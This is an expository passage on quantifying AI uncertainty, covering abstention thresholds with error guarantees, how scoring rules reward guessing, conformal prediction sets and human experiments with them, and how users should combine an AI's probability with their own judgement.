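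Dong and Shinnou (2026) proved this kind of guarantee for language models in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* and tested the method on seven open models. They scored each question by semantic entropy, the measure of disagreement in meaning, calculated from ten answers. On a set of trivia questions, Qwen2.5-14B got 8.8% wrong when it answered everything. With a target of 5%, it answered 62% of the questions on average and got 4.0% of those wrong.

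Weaker models often could not meet the target. Vicuna-7B got 41% of a set of common-sense questions wrong, and none of 100 random samples produced an acceptable threshold for a 5% error target. For Vicuna-13B, 14 of the 100 samples did, but the average error rate at those thresholds was 5.5%. The guarantee counts a sample with no acceptable threshold as a success, so it gives little assurance about a threshold when only unusually lucky samples produce one. Dong and Shinnou also skipped the correction for multiple thresholds in their experiments, arguing that the error rate changes almost steadily with the threshold. Their proof assumes the correction, so it doesn't fully cover the thresholds they tested.

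### What breaks the guarantee

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the past and new cases would not change their joint probability. In practice, the new questions have to resemble the sample, and the system has to stay the same.

Even when this holds, one group of questions can have a much higher error rate than the average. The 100 obscure questions in the running example produced 64 of the 100 errors. Suppose 30 of them pass the threshold, and 10 of those 30 answers are wrong. The selective risk is still 3.75% for all 800 answers but 33% for the obscure ones, so someone who asks mainly obscure questions gets little protection.

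*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by setting a threshold for each group and correcting for the number of groups. If a question fails its own group's threshold, the system tries a broader one, set using only the questions that the narrower thresholds left unanswered.

They tested this on school science questions grouped by difficulty, with a target error rate of 10%. With a single threshold, Qwen3-4B answered 85% of the questions, and its error rate exceeded the target in 11% of 500 trials. With a separate threshold for each group, it answered 48% and never exceeded the target. Its error rate averaged only 1.8%, so it probably declined many questions it could have answered while staying within the target.

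The single threshold was supposed to fail in at most 5% of trials, but it failed more often. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small sample. The threshold was also the most permissive of 100 candidates, and an apparent lack of correction for trying so many may have contributed.

A change in the mix of questions does more damage. If obscure questions rose from a tenth to half of the total in the running example, and the advisor's answer rate and accuracy on each kind of question stayed the same, the selective risk would rise from 3.75% to about 10.6%. The overall answer rate would also fall from 80% to 58%, so a developer can notice this kind of change without checking any answers.

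Salem and colleagues tried a milder shift, raising the share of hard questions from a third to a half. With a single threshold, Qwen3-4B then exceeded the 10% target in 47% of trials. They had defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, which could have exaggerated the effect. When they defined it by another model's confidence instead, a single threshold still exceeded the target in 31% to 39% of trials across three models, compared with 2% to 7% when each difficulty level had its own threshold.

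A new prompt can break the guarantee even if the questions stay the same. When Salem and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B to reason step by step but kept the old threshold, its selective risk rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. A new threshold lowered the risk to 6.7%, but the model then answered only 36% of the questions. Rewording the prompt more formally made almost no difference, so a developer can't tell from the size of an edit whether the threshold still works.

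Errors made with high confidence pass even a strict threshold. In the earlier test with buried evidence, a threshold of 90% would have left GPT-5.6 Sol with a selective risk of 19%. If such errors are in the sample, they raise the bound, and the developer learns that the target cannot be met. But they break the guarantee if they appear later, for example when a law changes and the model keeps giving the old rule with the same confidence. The answer rate does not reveal these later errors, so the developer has to keep checking a random sample of new answers.

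The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the labels. Dong and Shinnou counted a trivia answer as right if its wording was similar enough to the reference answer, so their method limits the rate of dissimilar answers, which may differ from the rate of wrong ones. Random labelling mistakes are less dangerous. When Salem and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels at random, most of the flips marked right answers as wrong, so the system became much more cautious and its answer rate fell from 85% to about 9%.

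### Grading that rewards guessing

A language model can also say "I don't know" without an external threshold, but it often guesses instead. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a two-part explanation. A model first learns to imitate a large body of text, which produces errors on facts that follow no pattern, even if the text contains no mistakes. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the tests developers use to compare models discourage this.

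Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". If a model's guess at a birthday has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and declining earns none. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that sometimes answers "I don't know". Developers select models and training methods partly by these scores, so they may be selecting for guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* adds that the tests do not directly cause hallucinations.

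A penalty for errors removes the incentive to guess. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *k* and declining earns 0, a model with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) from answering. This is positive only when *p* > *k*/(*k* + 1). This is Chow's rule again, because declining scores 1 point less than a right answer and an error scores *k* + 1 points less.

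Some newer tests penalise errors. Artificial Analysis' net score sets *k* = 1, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that answer from a collection of documents and sets *k* = 4, which raises the threshold to 80%. But *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) examined four reasoning benchmarks and found that none gave credit for declining.

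In their *Nature* follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and decline when the penalty is high. They tested four frontier models of the time on 4,326 factual questions. They also tried a simple safeguard in which the model answered twice and declined if its answers were inconsistent.

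With ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61% but raised its net score from 0.43 to 0.52. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models at every penalty, including zero. At zero penalty, the model had to answer and used the second attempt to pick the better response.

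This is good evidence that accuracy scores can make a useful safeguard look harmful, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in current models comes from such scores. The models also followed the stated rule poorly. They declined more often as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better to decline every question.

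Later studies suggest that models respond more to the wording of the offer to decline than to the stakes. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models. When the prompt told them to answer only if they were at least 75% likely to be right, they declined 20% of the questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the share they declined by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased that share.

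*I-CALM* (2026) reports something similar for GPT-5 mini. When the prompt offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for declining, 42% of the model's answers were wrong. With a penalty of 100 for a wrong answer, it should have answered only when it was more than 99% sure, but 43% of its answers were still wrong. With a reward of 40 for declining, it should never have answered, but it still answered some questions and got 29% of those wrong. A user who writes "only answer if you are 95% sure" therefore has little reason to expect an error rate of 5%.

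### Models trained to decline

Developers can instead train a model to decline. R-Tuning shows the model examples of admitting uncertainty when a question is beyond its knowledge. TruthRL uses reinforcement learning, giving the model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for an error. UCPO, a newer method, adjusts the reward for declining as training proceeds.

Zhang and colleagues compared these methods with thresholds applied afterwards. They tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions, and adjusted each threshold to match the trained model's answer rate. They also tried training a model only to answer accurately and then adding a threshold. The figures below are average selective risks. The thresholds use a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right.

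| Training method | Model trained to decline | Original model with threshold | Model trained for accuracy, with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

Only TruthRL beat a threshold on the original model. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues split selective risk into two effects. If *w* is the answer rate and *e* the error rate before any training or declining, the selective risk is

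*e*/*w* − *G* − *D*(1 − *w*)/*w*.

*D* is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong. *G* is the net number of errors that training corrects, divided by the number of questions answered. In the running example, *e* is 10%, *w* is 80%, *D* is 70/200 = 35% and *G* is 0, so the selective risk is 12.5% − 8.75% = 3.75%.

*D* averaged 84.3% for TruthRL. It reached 84.6% for a threshold based on semantic entropy, but only 59.5% for one based on averaged token probabilities. TruthRL was therefore no better than the semantic entropy threshold at choosing what to decline. Its advantage came from giving more right answers, with an average *G* of about 5 percentage points.

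Training for accuracy and adding a threshold with the probe gave a lower selective risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, by an average of 1.5 points. Nearly all of that gain came from one of the three models, so the two approaches are roughly equal on accuracy. The threshold's clearer advantage is that a developer can adjust it, so one model can serve both a doctor and a quiz player, who need different answer rates. By contrast, when Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with rewards for declining that ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, the answer rate changed by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings.

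*Abstention as an Action* (2026) explains why this kind of training can get stuck. When a model declines nearly every time, its attempts all earn the same score, which leaves the training method no difference in reward to learn from. This is a practical problem for Kalai and colleagues' proposal, because a model may not learn the right behaviour even when the scoring rule rewards it.

Another option is to reward a model for giving an accurate confidence and leave the choice of threshold to the user. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) derives such rewards by combining Kalai and colleagues' scores over all possible thresholds. A model that gives a confidence of *q* counts as answering at every threshold below *q* and declining at the rest. With one choice of weights, a model whose true chance of being right is *p* has an expected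 score of *pq* − *q*²/2, which is highest when the confidence it gives equals that chance (*q* = *p*).

A system can also decline partway through an answer. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to estimate, as the model writes, the chance that its final answer will be right. The model stops when this chance falls below the value of declining, which extends Chow's rule to every step of the answer. On olympiad mathematics problems, a Qwen model was right 43% of the time when it answered everything, and 91% of the time on the problems it answered when it declined nine in ten. The best alternative method reached 75% at the same answer rate. Stopping early also saves much of the computation the model would have spent on wrong answers.

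## Using sets of answers with a coverage guarantee

Instead of declining a question and giving the user nothing to work with, a system could return a short list of candidate answers, called a prediction set. The set has one candidate when the question looks easy and several when it looks hard. Coverage is the share of these sets that contain the right answer. Conformal prediction is a family of methods for building sets that reach a chosen coverage with any model. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) traces these methods to Vladimir Vovk and collaborators in the 1990s.

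### Building a set

The common version, split conformal prediction, needs a model that gives each possible answer a probability. It also needs some cases with known answers that the model did not see in training. The developer first chooses α, the share of sets that may miss the right answer. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the remaining steps:

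1. For each of the *n* known cases, calculate a score for how badly the right answer fits the model. A simple score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave that answer.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. The cutoff is the score at rank ⌈(1 − α)(*n* + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
3. For a new case, score every possible answer in the same way and include each one that scores no higher than the cutoff.

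With 19 cases and α = 0.1, the rank is 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the cutoff is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new case includes every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%. When the model gives four possible diagnoses 70%, 18%, 9% and 3%, the set contains the first two. When it gives one diagnosis 97%, the set contains only that one.

The method needs at least 9 known cases to exclude any answers at a 90% coverage target, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. With only eight cases and α = 0.1, the cutoff would be the ninth smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist, so the set has to include every possible answer.

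### Why the guarantee holds

The 19 old scores and the score of the right answer in the new case make 20 scores in total. If the cases are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20, so it has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of being among the 18 smallest. If it is among them, at most 17 of the old scores are smaller, so the new score is no higher than the 18th smallest old score, and the right answer is in the set.

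For other values of *n* and α, the same argument gives a probability of ⌈(1 − α)(*n* + 1)⌉/(*n* + 1), which is never less than 1 − α. Ties between scores can only raise the probability.

The proof holds however good or bad the model is. A poor model reaches the same coverage with larger sets, and one that assigned probabilities at random would have to list about 90% of all possible answers to reach 90% coverage. A user who hears that a system has 90% coverage should therefore ask how long its lists are. In the running example, the advisor's single answer is right 90% of the time, so that answer alone is a prediction set with 90% coverage. Longer lists are useful only if the user wants coverage above 90%.

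### Coverage on average and coverage for one case

The guarantee is an average over cases. Suppose a system covers 99% of the easy four fifths of questions and 79% of the hard fifth. Its overall coverage is 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 79% = 95%, which is the guaranteed level. But a user with a hard question who expects a 5% chance of a miss faces a 21% chance. Hullman and colleagues note that applied papers sometimes make this mistake and describe conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty.

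The guarantee is also an average over the samples of known cases that the developer might have drawn. An unlucky sample gives a cutoff that is too low, and the system then uses that cutoff for every later set. With 19 independent cases and a target of 90%, there is about an 8% chance that the system's long-run coverage is below 80%. With 1,000 cases, long-run coverage is between about 88% and 92% for 95% of samples.

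Users would prefer a guarantee for each individual case, but no method can provide a useful one without further assumptions. If one photograph in a million is of an odd kind for which the usual visual clues are misleading, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain none of them, and the method will build the same sets as it would if that kind didn't exist. To guarantee 90% coverage for every photograph whether or not the odd kind exists, its sets for that kind must allow for answers that the sample gives no reason to expect. Any kind of photograph could be the odd one, so the method ends up listing nearly every possible answer in every set.

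The developer can rule out such surprises with assumptions, for example that similar cases have similar answers, or that there are only a few kinds of case and each comes up often.

One compromise is to guarantee coverage within each group. The developer sets a separate cutoff for each group, as Salem and colleagues did with thresholds for declining, and the ranking argument then holds within every group. In the example above, the hard fifth would get longer lists until its coverage reached 95%. Finer groups require more known cases. The reference class problem also remains, because the guarantee for each group is still an average.

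As with thresholds, the guarantee can also fail when new cases differ from the old ones. Hullman and colleagues describe methods that use what the developer knows about the change to give some old cases more weight, and others that adjust the cutoff as recent misses are discovered.

### Removing claims from a text

A chatbot's written answer has no fixed list of alternatives for a developer to score. In 2024, Mohri and Hashimoto proposed starting instead with the model's full response and removing claims until the rest is probably free of errors. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) explains how this works. The system splits each response into separate claims and gives each a confidence score. For each response with known errors, the developer finds the highest score given to a false claim. Removing every claim with that score or lower would have removed all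 the false ones.

The cutoff is the value at the same rank as before, now among these highest scores. With 19 responses and α = 0.1, it is the 18th smallest. If the system removes every claim that scores at or below the cutoff, the ranking argument gives at least a 90% chance that no false claim remains.

This is a demanding standard for a long response, since 20 independent claims that are each 99% likely to be right have only an 82% chance of all being right. The system may therefore have to remove many true claims to get rid of a few false ones. Suppose a response contains nine true claims and one false one, and the false claim has a higher confidence score than six of the true ones. Removing the false claim then means removing those six too. In the extreme, a system can meet any target by returning an empty response.

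At a given target, more useful content survives when the model makes fewer false claims and when its confidence scores better separate true claims from false ones. Someone choosing between such systems should compare the share of true claims each one keeps, since the guarantee does not limit how many true claims a system can remove.

Several later methods are meant to make the remaining text more useful. For image descriptions, *IntroConformal* (2026) limits the expected share of false claims among those kept. This guarantee is weaker, because a text can contain a false claim and still meet the target, but it lets the system keep more claims. It is better suited to a reader who uses claims one at a time than to one who acts on the whole text.

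Removing claims can also break an argument, because later steps may depend on them. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) uses a map of which claims depend on which to require that the remaining claims be coherent as well as true. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that this method assumes access to the true logical dependencies, which may not be available in practice.

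A short answer may consist of a single claim, so removing that claim leaves no answer. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) proposes making such an answer less specific instead. For example, a system that is unsure whether a bridge opened in 1932 could say that the bridge opened in the 1930s. This is probably more useful than no answer when the reader only needs a rough date.

All these guarantees, like thresholds, depend on accurate labels. They also don't protect against misleading omissions. If a response says that a drug is safe for most adults but dangerous in pregnancy, and the system is less confident of the second claim, it may remove only the warning. The remaining text contains no false claim, but a pregnant reader would have been better off with the original.

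### Deciding with a set

A user who receives a set still has to choose what to do. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, argue that sets are the right tool for people who want to guard against bad outcomes by seeking the best result they can count on in, say, 90% of cases. In finance, this is called value at risk. Someone who wants the lowest expected loss should use calibrated probabilities instead.

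For that goal, the best way to use a set is the max-min rule. The user finds each action's worst result across the answers in the set, then takes the action whose worst result is least bad. Suppose a doctor gives a photograph of a patient's skin to a system with 90% coverage, and it returns psoriasis and melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Prescribing a cream has a loss of 0 if the patient has psoriasis and 100 if the patient has melanoma. Referring the patient to a specialist has a loss of 20 either way. The worst result is 100 for the cream and 20 for the referral, so the doctor should refer the patient.

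Whenever the set contains the right diagnosis, the loss is no greater than the limit the doctor calculated from that set. Over many patients, the doctor's losses will therefore stay within these limits at least 90% of the time. Kiyani and colleagues prove that if the doctor knows only the sets and their average coverage, no other rule gives a better worst-case result by this standard.

They also prove that a decision-maker with this goal loses nothing by working from sets if the designer builds them for the decision at hand. The best set contains the answers for which the chosen action does well enough. Its contents depend on the losses, so a hospital and an insurer might need different sets from the same model.

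Hullman and colleagues reply that a set does not show which of its members is more likely. With the 15% cutoff from the earlier example, the model might give melanoma a probability of 16% or 60%. If those probabilities are accurate, the cream has an expected loss of 16 at 16% and 60 at 60%, while a referral loses 20 either way. A doctor who wants the lowest expected loss should prescribe the cream at 16% and refer at 60%, but the set is the same in both cases. Hullman and colleagues conclude that the best use of a set is undefined for such a decision-maker.

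The coverage figure applies to the whole set, so the user has to guess how likely each answer in it is. In one example, someone thinks that three answers, A, B and C, have probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and then sees a set containing B and C with a coverage of 95%. Keeping B twice as likely as C gives 63% and 32%. Treating the two as equally likely gives 50% each. The set does not justify either calculation. A user who knew how often each answer had been right for each set could work out the probabilities properly, but would then no longer need the coverage figure.

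Kiyani and colleagues recommend probabilities for minimising expected loss, and Hullman and colleagues accept that the max-min rule may suit some medical decisions, so the two papers mainly disagree about how many decisions call for that kind of caution. Hullman and colleagues seem right that a calibrated probability is more useful than a set under the expected-loss rule used so far. The best argument for sets is that calibrating the probabilities of many possible answers takes a very large amount of data, while a conformal cutoff needs far less.

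Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, offer a rule for people who want a low expected loss but have only a set. They assume the worst about everything the set leaves open. If the largest loss from an action is ℓ_in for answers inside the set and ℓ_out for answers outside it, the worst possible expected loss is

ℓ_in + α × max(ℓ_out − ℓ_in, 0).

At most a share α of the probability can lie outside the set. If the worst possible loss is larger outside the set than inside it, the worst case puts all of that share on the worst answer outside and the rest on the worst answer inside. The user should choose the action with the lowest expected loss in this worst case.

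The second term matters when a rare mistake would be disastrous. Suppose the doctor's next set contains only psoriasis and eczema, the cream loses 5 if the patient has eczema, and treating melanoma with the cream would now lose 1,000. The max-min rule covers only the diseases in the set, so it favors the cream, whose worst loss there is 5, over a referral, whose worst loss is 20. With α = 0.1, Wang and Dobriban's rule gives the cream 5 + 0.1 × 995 = 104.5 and favors a referral.

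In their tests on medical diagnosis and other high-stakes tasks, this rule led to fewer critical mistakes than the max-min rule. But it can be far too cautious. For example, if the real chance of melanoma were 1%, the cream's expected loss would be at most about 15, so the doctor should prescribe it. The derivation also assumes that coverage holds for each individual case, which a system cannot normally guarantee, as explained above.

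Some decisions change the outcome itself, such as when a treatment affects whether a patient recovers. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) extends the max-min rule to these decisions by using a separate set of likely outcomes for each action.

### From coverage to accuracy

High coverage does not guarantee that the user's final choice is correct. In the running example, suppose the system returns one answer to each of the 800 unflagged questions and four candidates for each of the 200 flagged ones. If 770 of the single answers are right and 190 of the lists contain the right answer, overall coverage is (770 + 190)/1,000 = 96%, but the user still has to pick the right answer from each of those 190 lists.

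*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extreme users. One recognises the right answer whenever it is on the list, so this user's accuracy equals the coverage, 95% for the flagged questions. The other picks from the list at random and would be right only about 24% of the time. If choosing from the list takes 5 units of effort, as a check does, the expected loss per flagged question is 10 for the first user and 81 for the second, compared with 12 for checking the advisor's single answer. The list is therefore better than the check only for a user who would get more than 93% of the flagged questions right with it.

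### Experiments with optional sets

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a pre-registered trial with three tasks. Participants identified objects in photographs that appeared for about a fifth of a second, named the emotion in Reddit comments, or classified names in sentences from Wikipedia. For each task, 50 people worked without AI, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. The two kinds of list had about the same coverage, but the conformal sets varied in length and averaged 1.7 to 2.5 answers rather than three. People could choose an answer that was not on the list.

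People were more accurate with conformal sets than with lists of three answers on all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. They were also more accurate than people without AI. The benefit was largest when the set contained a single answer, so conformal sets seem to help partly because their length shows how confident the model is.

The model alone still did better than people with conformal sets on two of the three tasks. On the emotion task, the model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time. People were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with lists of three, although both kinds of list contained the right answer more than 90% of the time. The screen did not show which answer the model ranked most likely. Someone who picked that answer would have beaten the average participant, so the display left out the model's most useful output. Hullman and colleagues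 describe this gap in their theoretical work.

Accuracy also depended on the size of the sets. In a follow-up on the emotion task, Cresswell and colleagues used a less refined method that raised the average size from 2.49 to 2.77 answers at the same target coverage. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, mainly because fewer sets contained only one answer.

People doing the emotion task read, "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of" the listed options. That figure is an average over all cases, so it was probably too low for some sets and too high for others. People chose an answer from the set 92% of the time. On the other two tasks, they did so 95% of the time when the stated probability was 94%, and 99% of the time when it was 98%. This resembles probability matching, which helps only if people choose answers outside the set mainly when the set doesn't contain the correct one.

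Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, tested much longer lists. They asked 600 people to label 16 images each from 1,000 possible labels, and paid a bonus for each right answer. Each group saw either no AI predictions, the model's top answer, its top ten answers, or a conformal set with a target coverage of 95%. Only the top-one and top-ten predictions came with confidence figures. Everyone could search for other labels. Twelve of each person's 16 images had heavy distortion, such as blur or artificial snow, to represent cases unlike those the model had learned from.

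People's overall accuracy was 41% without AI, 63% with the top answer, 64% with the top ten and 66% with sets, but the results differed greatly between kinds of image. The last three columns of the table below show people's accuracy with each display.

| Images | Average set length | Model's top answer right | With top answer | With top ten | With set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, shorter sets | 8 | 40% | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
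| Distorted, easy | 17 | 100% | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Distorted, hard, shorter sets | 30 | 0% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Distorted, hard, longer sets | 91 | 10% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

Sets of answers helped people most when the model's top answer was usually wrong. When the top answer was always right, a longer set gave people more chances to choose a wrong one. On ordinary hard images with long sets, which averaged about 52 labels, people using the sets chose the right label only 52.8% of the time, although 90% of those sets contained it.

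On the hardest distorted images, people without AI were right 52.2% of the time, so even the sets didn't help. Showing people the AI's top answer or its top ten answers clearly hurt accuracy on these images. On the hard distorted images with shorter sets, people without AI were right only 23.6% of the time, and the sets nearly doubled that rate.

The small overall advantage of sets depends on the mix of images. Zhang and colleagues deliberately made half the images hard and three quarters of them distorted. On ordinary images, the model's top answer was right 82.5% of the time. In everyday use, with more easy images, showing only the top answer might do better. The distortion also broke exchangeability, so the 95% guarantee no longer applied. Coverage still stayed at 90% or more for the images in the experiment, and at about 80% in other samples, because the sets grew much longer.

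Participants overestimated the AI's value to them. Sets raised the expected bonus by about $1 compared with having no AI, but people said they would pay an average of $1.78 to have them for another round. They offered slightly more for the top ten, even though it had earned them less than the sets.

### Restricting people to the set

A designer can also require people to choose from the set, which means they cannot be right when the set misses the answer. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) compared this strict version with a lenient one, in which people could select "Other" and then pick any category. In the study, 2,751 people made 194,407 choices about images in 16 categories. People were right 76.0% of the time on their own, and the model was right 84.8% of the time.

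The strict version gave higher accuracy across the whole range of competitive coverage targets. To see why this can happen, suppose 950 of 1,000 sets contain the right answer. Choosing an answer outside one of those 950 sets is always an error. If people do this in 40 cases, and would have got 30 of them right by choosing from the set, they lose 30 right answers. To make up for this, they would have to find the right answer in 30 of the 50 cases where the set misses it. Those cases are often hard, so few people are likely to manage it.

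The experiment also supports keeping the sets small. Unless the images were very easy, people were more accurate with smaller sets, as long as the sets contained the right answer. Raising the coverage target makes the sets larger, so they miss the right answer less often, but people find it harder to pick out. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez try different targets and look for the one that gives people the highest final accuracy. Treating coverage as a setting to adjust rather than as the goal seems sensible when people's accuracy is what matters.

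Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, applied the same idea to a series of decisions. In their experiment, 1,600 people each played ten rounds of a game in which a wildfire spreads across a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, the player chose one burning tile to put out. An AI system scored the burning tiles, and the player could choose only from those with scores close to the best. A single setting controlled how close the scores had to be, and it could leave the player free to choose any burning tile or with almost no choice.

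At the best setting, people scored about 30% better than people playing without help and 2.3% better than the AI playing alone. The small gain over the AI is notable because the AI was much better at the game than the unaided players. It means that people improved on the AI's own play when they chose among its preferred options.

Straitouri and colleagues found the best setting by comparing many, which may exaggerate the gain somewhat, and their game is much simpler than managing a real fire. The sets also have no coverage guarantee. They chose the size of the sets entirely by how well people played, so a developer using the method needs a way to measure the results of people's decisions, and has to measure them again if the AI or the people change.

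## Combining the AI's answer with your own judgement

Suppose a user has already thought about a question with two possible answers, A and B, before seeing the AI's answer. The user thinks A is 70% likely to be right, and the AI assigns B a probability of 80%. The user and the AI are both calibrated and used separate evidence, and A and B were equally likely before either considered that evidence.

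Bayes' rule, which determines how evidence should change a probability, is easiest to apply with odds. The odds for an answer are the chance that it is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. The AI's odds for B are 80/20 = 4, and the user's are 30/70 = 0.43. Odds from separate evidence multiply, so the combined odds are 4 × 0.43 = 1.71, which is a probability of 1.71/2.71, or about 63%. The user should now favour B, but with much less confidence than the AI. If the user was overconfident, as people in experiments often are, the probability of B should be higher. For example, if the user's confidence in A should have been 60% instead of 70%, the probability of B would be 73%.

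When the two answers were not equally likely at the start, both opinions already include the starting odds, so the user should divide by them once:

(user's odds × AI's odds)/starting odds.

Suppose B had only a 20% chance at the start, which is odds of 0.25. The combined odds are then 1.71/0.25 = 6.86, or a probability of 87%. This is higher than either party's estimate because both had found evidence for B. Although the user still thought B unlikely, at 30%, their evidence had raised its probability from 20%.

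Separate pieces of evidence can together make an unlikely conclusion probable. In an example from Amin and colleagues, one person in a thousand has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises a patient's chance of having the disease to 6.5%, which might not justify treatment, but a second raises it to 83.1%, which could.

In the running example, the user alone is right 80% of the time and the AI 90%. If a yes-or-no question starts at even odds and their evidence is independent, an answer they agree on has odds of 4 × 9 = 36 to 1 of being right, a probability of 97.3%. The 2.7% chance of error is below the 6.25% break-even rate, so the user can skip the check. If they disagree, the odds that the AI is right are 9 to 4, a probability of 69%. The 31% chance of error is far above the break-even rate, so a check is well worth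 doing.

### When both have used the same evidence

If the AI has already used everything the user knows, and used it well, the user's opinion should add nothing. An AI answer that is 90% likely to be right stays at 90% whether or not the user agrees. A user who multiplied the AI's odds by their own would take agreement to mean 97.3%, and would skip a check that the actual 10% chance of error makes worthwhile.

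Most cases lie in between. Suppose the user and the AI both read the same report, which on its own would make the answer 75% likely, and each also had separate evidence. Both opinions include the report's odds of 3, so the user should divide by 3 to count them once. The combined odds are then 36/3 = 12, a probability of 92.3%. The chance of error is 7.7%, so the user should still check.

Economists call failing to make this correction "correlation neglect". Amin and colleagues study it with a model in which the person and the AI each average some of the available pieces of evidence. They define the overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has.

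A small case of their model shows that double counting can make a user worse off than ignoring the AI, even when the AI has useful new information. Suppose the user estimates a temperature by averaging ten equally good readings. The AI averages five readings, four of which the user already has, so the overlap is 80%. The best estimate averages the 11 different readings, and its expected squared error is 1/11, or 9.1%, of a single reading's. A user who treats the AI's average as five new readings counts four of them twice, which raises the error to 10.2%. Ignoring the AI would give an error of 10%.

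Amin and colleagues then work out the best arrangement for a person who always makes this mistake. When overlap is low, advice from even a weak AI helps. When overlap is moderate, advice from a weak AI does harm, and only a more capable AI's advice is useful. When overlap is high, advice is never the best arrangement, so the person should decide alone while the AI is weak and hand over the decision once it is strong.

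A better model that draws on the same sources as its predecessor has roughly the same overlap, because it picks up familiar and new information in similar proportions. Connecting the AI to a source the user cannot see, such as a new database, would change the overlap more. These results assume that the user knows exactly how accurate the AI is and misjudges only the overlap, whereas real users make other mistakes as well.

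### When to adopt the AI's probability as your own

Philosophers have studied when a person should adopt an expert's probability as their own. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, separates deference to an advisor's information from deference to her judgement, meaning how she draws conclusions from that information. He defers to his weather forecaster on both counts because she has all his information about the weather and more, and she interprets it well. If she gives a probability of 60%, he adopts it.

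A listener shouldn't simply adopt an expert's probability when the listener knows something relevant that the expert doesn't. Elga imagines that he has been secretly seeding the clouds to make rain, while a forecaster who doesn't know this puts the chance of rain at 5%. Instead of adopting her 5%, he should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls this treating her as a guru rather than as an expert.

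When a user knows relevant facts that the AI wasn't given, they can often add them to the question and ask again. It is safer to leave out the conclusion they drew from those facts, because the AI may build that opinion into its answer, and its agreement would then be worth little as a second opinion.

Elga thinks complete deference is rarely justified. If a weather forecaster predicted a rain of eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy. Even a perfect advisor does not deserve absolute trust, because listeners cannot be certain they picked a good one.

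For partial deference, Elga proposes that when you discover a disagreement, you should give yourself the same chance of being right that you would have given before thinking the question through, if you had been told that this kind of disagreement would arise. With an advisor you consider your equal, that chance is normally 50%. Suppose two friends think themselves equally good judges of horse races, but one of them believes she is right in 70% of their disagreements. After 100 disagreements, she would conclude that she had been right about 70 times and was clearly the better judge. Elga considers it absurd to reach that conclusion without learning the result of a single race.

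Some philosophers reply that whoever assessed the evidence correctly may stick to that assessment. Elga answers that comparing opinions gives neither friend any evidence about which of them that is. His argument seems right for someone who has only the two opinions to go on, as a user of an AI usually does.

The rule also applies to better and worse advisors. A user who knows that the AI is right in 80% of their disagreements should give its answer an 80% chance, however convincing the user's own reasoning seems. The details of the disagreement can change the figure. If two people split a modest restaurant bill and one calculates a share of $28 and the other $280, the first can reasonably be confident of being right, because answers that look absurd are usually wrong. A user can overrule an AI whose answer is far outside the plausible range if such answers have usually been wrong.

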